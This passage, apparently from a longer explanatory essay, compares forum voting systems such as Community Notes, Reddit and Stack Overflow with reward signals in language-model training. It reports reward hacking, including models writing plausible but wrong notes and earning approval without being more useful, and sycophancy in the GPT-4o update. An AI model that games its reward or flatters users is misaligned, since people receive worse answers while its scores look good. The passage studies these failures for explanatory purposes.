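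An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does reach the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy equally close to the starting model, without giving each answer a score. With the five voters and no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, the policy would always choose A, however often C appeared in the comparisons. If a majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy would choose each of the three answers some of the time.

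These are constructed worst cases, so they don't measure how much satisfaction real users have lost. Average satisfaction can also be high even when a minority is dissatisfied. Nash learning would give two of the five voters their last choice every time.

### Community Notes and approval from both sides

Bridging instead requires approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note publicly on the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* is a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

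The system began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", and researchers warned that an organised group could abuse that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described its replacement, which predicts every rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how lenient the rater is. The two f terms represent the rater's and the note's viewpoints, and their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note's score, i(note), is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

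The software has no data on raters' beliefs beyond their ratings. It uses matrix factorisation to find the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and the main division it finds on X corresponds closely to left and right in politics.

Suppose μ and leniency sum to 0.3 for every rater, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side call a note helpful and ten on the other call it unhelpful. The values that fit are a note viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. A second note is rated helpful by 80% of each side, so its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.5.

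*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule that a note is shown if its score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. The second note passes and the first fails, despite its 90% approval. Net votes would have ranked the first note higher, 80 to 60.

The calculation also pulls scores towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings. This works like the pseudo-votes that some forums add to new items. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

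The current formula has only one viewpoint scale, so it can require agreement across only one divide. A group that differs from both left and right, perhaps over religion or disability, gets no comparable protection.

### How well Community Notes works

Wojcik and colleagues found in survey experiments that the notes the algorithm selected improved people's understanding of misleading posts. People who saw notes on Twitter were also less likely to reshare the posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That subject has plenty of authoritative sources, so notes about breaking news may be less reliable.

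Most notes are never published. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes people submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. Those notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most readers had already seen the post. Meta reported publishing about 6%. Some of the unpublished notes were surely inaccurate or unnecessary, but one study found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never showed it.

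A shortage of ratings explains part of this. Of the notes on X still waiting for a decision in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. Authors also lose interest when their notes don't appear, and the share still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

Truong and colleagues measured how often the algorithm itself makes mistakes by running X's published code on simulated ratings, for which they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it consistently held back more than 40%, even though every rater was honest.

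The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. Once about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, and this worked well while there were few saboteurs. Above 12%, the saboteurs' ratings changed those decisions, so the filter no longer detected them. Groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could also suppress helpful notes with a chosen political leaning.

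Real saboteurs might not always recognise helpful notes, as the simulated ones could, and 12% of all raters on X would be a very large group to coordinate. But a much smaller group could be enough if it targeted a few notes with ten or so ratings each. Requiring approval from both sides stops one side from promoting a note alone, but it also makes notes easier to block. The old 84% rule had the same weakness, since 17 hostile ratings out of 100 were enough to stop a note.

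### Training models on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a note.
2. Put the predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula to estimate the note's score, i(note).
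3. Use that estimate as the reward for the model that writes notes.

An ordinary reward model could learn to favour notes that please the larger side, whereas this one would give a high reward only to notes it predicts both sides will accept. People would still rate every finished note and decide which ones appear.

Li and colleagues identified two main risks in the reward. A model might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on one bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest also rewarding some variety.

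*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X (2025)* describes an earlier, related method that used predicted ratings to choose between finished notes. A language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones, then a simulated jury of varied raters picks the best. Contributors rated the winning notes significantly more helpful than the best human notes.

By June 2026, X was running a note-writing system that included a version of the Grok language model trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that over four weeks the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. When the system and another writer both covered a post, the system's note came first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only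 from people, so AI and human writers partly covered different posts.

The system's results can't be credited to the trained model alone, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model with a detailed prompt, predicts which posts will get a note, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes after a few bad ratings. Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for the trained model, and they don't describe their training as reinforcement learning from community feedback. They also measure success by contributors' ratings, so a note that is wrong but persuades raters would count as a success.

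An AI writer can also earn good ratings without special training. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used an AI writer that relied on prompts and web searches. They ran it from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest among right-leaning raters.

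Even so, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18). A model trained on the original scores could therefore learn from differences in exposure, as models trained on Reddit votes do.

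Since February 2026, X has also let contributors suggest changes to notes drafted by a language model, which then revises the notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of such notes and found that the suggestions generally made them more helpful. X still showed these notes less often than notes written by people or by AI alone, and a major reason seemed to be that they received too few ratings.

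*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste (2026)* uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for a different method, which trains a model to predict which of two papers the scientific community receives better, as measured by citations. This resembles training on vote totals because it doesn't require approval from people who usually disagree.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer can also give different groups different answers, much as subreddits serve different groups of readers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group labellers by background or by the choices they make, then train a reward model for each group. In the example with five voters, the group of three would get A and the group of two would get B, so everyone would get their first choice.

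Training a separate reward model for each group requires more data. If a group provides 10% of 30,000 labels, its reward model has only 3,000 to learn from. The developer also needs to know which group a user belongs to, and a student asking about college may not mention their family's income. The gain can also be small, as Kumar and colleagues found when they gave reward models the name of the subreddit each question came from.

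Another method needs no groups and instead fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in the labels. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, models with 60% of the total weight would score A higher, and a chatbot could give A to 60% of users and B to the rest. That might suit requests for a poem, but it would be a poor way to answer a medical question, because a user shouldn't get the less popular advice by chance.

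Methods that fit a reward to each individual usually model a person's taste as a mixture of a few shared tastes, so they can estimate it from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation may reinforce what people already believe. Bridging has the opposite tendency because it favours text that people on both sides can accept.

### Separate votes for separate questions

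Some voters disagree because they are answering different questions. An upvote can mean "this is worth reading" or "I agree", and many readers may find a well-argued comment worth reading but disagree with its conclusion. LessWrong therefore lets readers cast two votes on a comment, one for overall approval and one for agreement. It displays both totals and ranks comments by approval.

If 70 readers approve of a comment and 30 disapprove, while 20 agree with it and 80 disagree, its approval total is 40 and its agreement total is −60. Readers can see that most voters disagreed with the comment but thought it worth reading. Separate totals depend on voters treating approval and agreement as different questions, and some will still withhold approval from anything they disagree with. When groups disagree about whether a comment deserves approval, the approval total can still reflect one side's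 taste, which bridging would detect.

Preference labels can mix questions in the same way. In Anthropic's 2022 data, labellers chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested these reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

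| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's training data didn't show which question each label answered, so the model averaged the answers to both. A developer who records the question can train a separate reward model for each and decide openly how to weigh them, for example by ruling that no amount of helpfulness can make up for serious harm.

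When nobody recorded the question, a reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Answers that do well on one question and badly on the other should get a wide range. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which cut the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell, from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method would also penalize an answer that one group of people badly needs and another dislikes, such as the one that mentions the Pell Grant.

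## What happens when content is optimised for the score

When a score determines what readers see, writers learn what raises it. Forum writers learn this slowly, from the votes on each post. A language model in training gets a reward for every answer it writes, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### What authors learn from votes

Reddit users have learned to post the same thing more than once. According to Dev and colleagues, Gilbert found in 2013 that readers overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, pointed out that Gilbert looked only at r/pics, which isn't representative of Reddit. Olson also found that over half of posts were ignored, but that figure covers all posts, not only those that later became popular.

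*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of research, describes a study of images that users had each submitted about 7.9 times on average. If a picture has a 10% chance of success at every attempt, eight attempts give it a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the picture stays the same. A second submission to the same subreddit usually did badly, so reposters had reason to try another community. Reposting also helps readers. Stoddard found that people submitted a link more often when it was popular elsewhere on the web, which gave Reddit users more chances to notice it.

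A better title also brings votes without improving the content. In the same study of images, posts with "good" titles scored three times as high after one day as posts with "bad" ones. Titles matter this much because many voters see nothing else. In a year of browsing records collected by Glenski and colleagues, 31% of participants cast more than four-fifths of their votes without first opening the post or its comments, and only 17% cast a fifth or less of their votes that way. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to vote without looking.

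On Stack Overflow, answering quickly helps an answer's score. The first answer collects votes that a better one posted a few minutes later does not get, which users call the "fastest gun in the west" problem. Ericson (2014), in *How big is the fastest gun in the west bias*, measured this on questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score. When the answers came one to five minutes apart, the first finished 0.43 points ahead on average, worth a little over 4 points of reputation to its author. The lead had more or less disappeared for answers half an hour apart.

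Ericson admitted that fast answerers may also be better programmers, in which case speed itself earns less than 0.43 points. The gap is small on any one question, and a clearly better second answer can overcome it. But it adds up for people who answer thousands of questions, who are also the most likely to adapt to it. On Skeptics, a Stack Exchange site about doubtful claims, the gap was 4.1 points.

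Some users manipulate the scoring system itself. A Stack Overflow user can offer a bounty of 50 to 500 points of their own reputation for a good answer. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) reports complaints that some askers awarded the bounty to a friend who had copied an earlier answer, and that groups used a bounty as an excuse to upvote one another's questions. Each upvote earns 10 points, so five upvotes are enough to recover a 50-point bounty.

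### Stack Overflow changes its sort order

For years Stack Overflow put the answer that the asker had accepted above all the others, whatever its score. One user complained that the green tick counted as "an infinite number of votes". The rule rewarded whoever satisfied the asker first, and it also influenced later voters. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2015 study in which an accepted answer went on to attract more votes than rivals that had scored at least as well before the asker chose.

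Pinning accepted answers also kept old ones in place. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), 44.1% of the obsolete answers were accepted. Most of these stayed unchanged after someone pointed out the problem, as their writers updated 30.7% of them, compared with 24.8% of the unaccepted ones.

Users had asked Stack Exchange to remove the pin since 2013. Philippe (2021), in *The Loop*, announced an experiment comparing the pinned order with a plain sort by score, and in September 2021 the company removed the pin on Stack Overflow. It asked its other sites whether they wanted the same change. A list compiled from their discussions had 28 sites for removing the pin and 10 for keeping it, and the company left it in place on sites that didn't ask for the change. One user objected that sites with tens of thousands of users were deciding on the votes of about 30 people.

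The accepted answer is often also the top-scoring one. On the site for TeX, a typesetting system, the two differed in 8,958 questions, or 4% of the total, according to *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*. Users there disagreed about which was better in those cases. Some said that askers accept the first thing that works, even if it works by luck. Others had seen impressive answers outscore relevant ones. In one discussion about a dark colour theme, the asker had switched their acceptance to a newer answer. After six months it was still only tied for eighth place in votes, so few readers would have found it if it had not been pinned to the top.

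Sorting by score brings back the advantage of age, because an answer from 2010 has had many more years to collect votes than a recent one. Stack Overflow responded with a "trending" sort, which gives recent votes more weight. If a vote lost half its weight every year (the company hasn't published such a half-life), 200 votes from five years ago would count for 6.25, and 20 votes from this month would count for almost 20. When Stack Exchange redesigned its sort menu in February 2022 to add the new option, it kept the highest score as the default. Only about 0.25% of visitors clicked the sort buttons, so an optional sort changes little about what most readers see or what authors gain by writing.

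### Why training presses harder

If a training run takes 10,000 steps and the policy writes 512 answers at each step, the reward model scores about 5.1 million answers. Stack Overflow's users took more than seven years to write 18.4 million. They also learned separately from the votes they received, and for many different reasons, whereas every reward in the training run adjusts the same weights towards a higher score.

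Readers also change their minds. A joke that earned thousands of votes the first time earns fewer once it is familiar, and readers can downvote a title that misled them. A reward model, however, normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so if it scores a confident tone too highly, it does so by the same amount throughout training.

Optimising a policy too far against a reward model leads to overoptimisation, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard that the reward stands for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled, then optimised against a smaller model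 and checked the results with the gold one.

In their simpler method, called best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the small model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one. α measures how useful the reward is at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, the value the researchers used.

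With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.90. The gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The small model's own score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score does not see the decline.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, with log d in place of the second d:

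gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n before its gold score peaked. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not raise the best gold score at a given distance, and acted much like stopping training early.

The gold labels came from a model and contained none of the disagreement found among people, so the numbers don't transfer to a commercial product. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which added noise to a third of its labels, still found a regular relationship between optimisation and results. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that policies trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also improve and then get worse as they move away from the starting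 model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each combining many small training changes that its staff had first tested separately. This one combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

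One of the changes turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an additional reward signal. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

This can happen even when the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training then makes flattery more common. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but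 had no evidence of a broad effect.

The tests before release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new model.

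That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, and thumbs ratings had also served as a reward in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, their ratings distort the training signal and also improve the test result. A forum would have the same difficulty if it counted votes on posts with misleading titles to find out whether such titles were a problem.

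Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that one default personality could not suit them all. Willison criticised it as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer explanation that followed. There, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try a model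 early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced the GPT‑4o update because it expected the change to be subtle.

None of these promises removes thumbs data from training. They add other evidence that can outweigh it, which is sensible if the signal is as useful as OpenAI says. But the account is OpenAI's own early assessment and includes no results for a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than the other changes.

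Sycophancy has also persisted since that update. In May 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both above the general rate. The figures don't show that user ratings caused the sycophancy, but they fit OpenAI's observation that people had begun to use chatbots for deeply personal advice, where agreement is pleasant and a user may not discover for months that the advice was bad.

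### Where training on user feedback has worked

Feedback is more reliable when users soon find out whether an answer was any good. Cursor, an editor for programmers, suggests the next few lines of code, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company described training the model directly on these reactions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

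0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Rewarding acceptances alone would have encouraged the model to interrupt programmers constantly. A programmer may still accept code with a hidden fault, which this reward would not detect.

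*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, is closer to the GPT-4o case. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers users would give a heart, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the share of answers that got hearts rose by 28%. This shows that the training earned more hearts, as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the answers improved. The researchers reported that the chatbot also found ways to earn hearts without being more useful, and that they had to balance the rewards carefully.

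### Picking the best of several noisy scores

A score can mislead even when nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer measures ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measurements fall within 10 points of the true score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring version will appear, on average, about 15 points better than it is.

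The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of versions, averaging about 20 points for 27 versions and 25 for 100. Collecting more votes on each version reduces it faster than testing fewer versions does, because four times as many votes halve the standard error and, with it, the exaggeration.

Versions usually differ in quality, so picking the highest score also finds better ones. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the error, the winner among ten versions scores about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead reflects better quality, and the rest is luck. If the standard deviation of quality is 20 points and the error is unchanged, the winner scores 34 points above average, and about 27 of those points reflect better quality.

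Best-of-n selection works the same way, with answers in place of versions and the reward model's mistakes in place of sampling error. In this simple calculation, luck accounts for a constant share of the winner's lead, so the winner's true quality never falls as n increases. But the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment did fall, so the reward model's mistakes must be worse among the answers it scores highest than among ordinary ones. This is plausible because the highest-scoring answers tend to be unusual, and few of the labels cover similar answers.

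### Private testing on Arena

Arena let developers test unreleased models on its public site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to release, while the other scores stayed unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

On Arena's scale, a model with about 1,200 votes against opponents of similar, known strength has a standard error of 10 points. If Meta's versions had been equally good and had each received that many votes, the top one would have scored about 20 points too high. Two identical copies of one model, submitted for the study, received scores 17 points apart. With a standard error of 10 points each, the typical gap would be 14, so this is about what chance would produce. Two different versions of another model finished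 38 points apart.

The study also criticised how Arena's data was distributed. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, and developers can train models on the prompts that visitors write. In the study's experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts similar to those on the site.

Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit models, and that this was not unfair to companies that chose to submit fewer. They published scores only for models that their developers had released, to stop companies from advertising their best score from testing. They pointed out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment on training data was weak evidence about human votes. They also rejected the study's simulations of selection, comparing them to a claim that basketball's best shooter is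 just the luckiest of a group of equally good players.

The basketball comparison is partly fair, because the versions in a private test may really differ, and then much of the winner's lead is genuine. But some of the lead is still luck, and publishing only the released model's score doesn't remove that part if the company released the model because it had scored highest. New votes reduce the exaggeration. If the winner's first 1,200 votes put it 15 points too high and it then receives 4,800 new ones, the combined score is only about 3 points too high. Dropping the votes that guided the choice would bring the exaggeration to zero on average.

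Llama 4 showed a second problem, which new votes would not have fixed. Meta advertised that an experimental version tuned for conversation ranked second on Arena, but released a different version for download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Arena changed its policy, saying that Meta had not interpreted it as expected. Much of the difference between the two versions was in style.

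### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena's developers had already described a correction for style in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)

The four x terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The length term, x₁, is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that typical differences are about 1. The weights w come from the votes, and the ranking uses only the models' scores.

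Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and no other weight was above 0.031. An answer with a length advantage of 1 on this scale should beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time, which is worth about 43 points in the ranking. After the correction, some models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers moved down, and several Claude and Llama models moved up. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

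The correction can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains a needed step or a useful example, and the formula treats these the same as padding. The correction also covers only the features in the formula, so a developer who can't gain by adding headings may still do so with flattery or a cheerful tone. The same limitation applies to WorldPM's results on answer length, since a reward model that looks better after a correction for length may still favour some other stylistic feature that its judges also favour.

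### Which forum remedies help

Lowering a score to allow for uncertainty helps when the problem is a shortage of data. A forum can subtract a margin from the score of an item with three votes, and a pessimistic reward model can do the same for an unusual answer. But the margin doesn't correct for luck when a site chooses between versions it has measured equally well. If each of ten models has a standard error of 10 points, subtracting 20 from every score doesn't change their order, so the luckiest one still comes first. The margin doesn't help against flattery either, because flattering answers get plenty of votes, which makes their scores fairly certain.

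A change to a forum's ranking rule takes effect quickly. When Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers to the top, the next visitor saw the new order. The old rule still affected the ranking, though, because answers kept the votes they had collected while pinned. In AI training, a developer who corrects a reward must also retrain the policy or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, restore an earlier version.

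Forums hide scores mainly to stop voters from copying one another. Dev and colleagues suggest also hiding an author's reputation until a reader has voted, because readers favour answers from people with gold badges. Authors would still see the votes on their own posts and learn from them. In AI training, a developer can't hide the reward from the policy, because the policy can't train without it.

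A developer can keep a separate measure out of training, such as a test for sycophancy or a panel of people who judge a sample of finished answers. If the reward rises while this measure falls, the developer can stop training. The measure becomes less reliable each time somebody uses it to choose between versions of the model. If a company tests 27 versions for sycophancy and releases the one with the best result, it has selected partly for luck on that test, and it needs new questions to find out how sycophantic that version is.

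New labels can also correct the reward model during training. A developer can pause, have people judge the policy's latest answers, and retrain the reward model with those labels added to its data. If the policy overuses a trick, the new labels can lower the trick's reward, much as a forum's readers may vote down a trick they have seen too often, but only if the labellers dislike it. In the GPT-4o trial, users seemed to like the new model, so more of the same feedback would probably have made the flattery worse.
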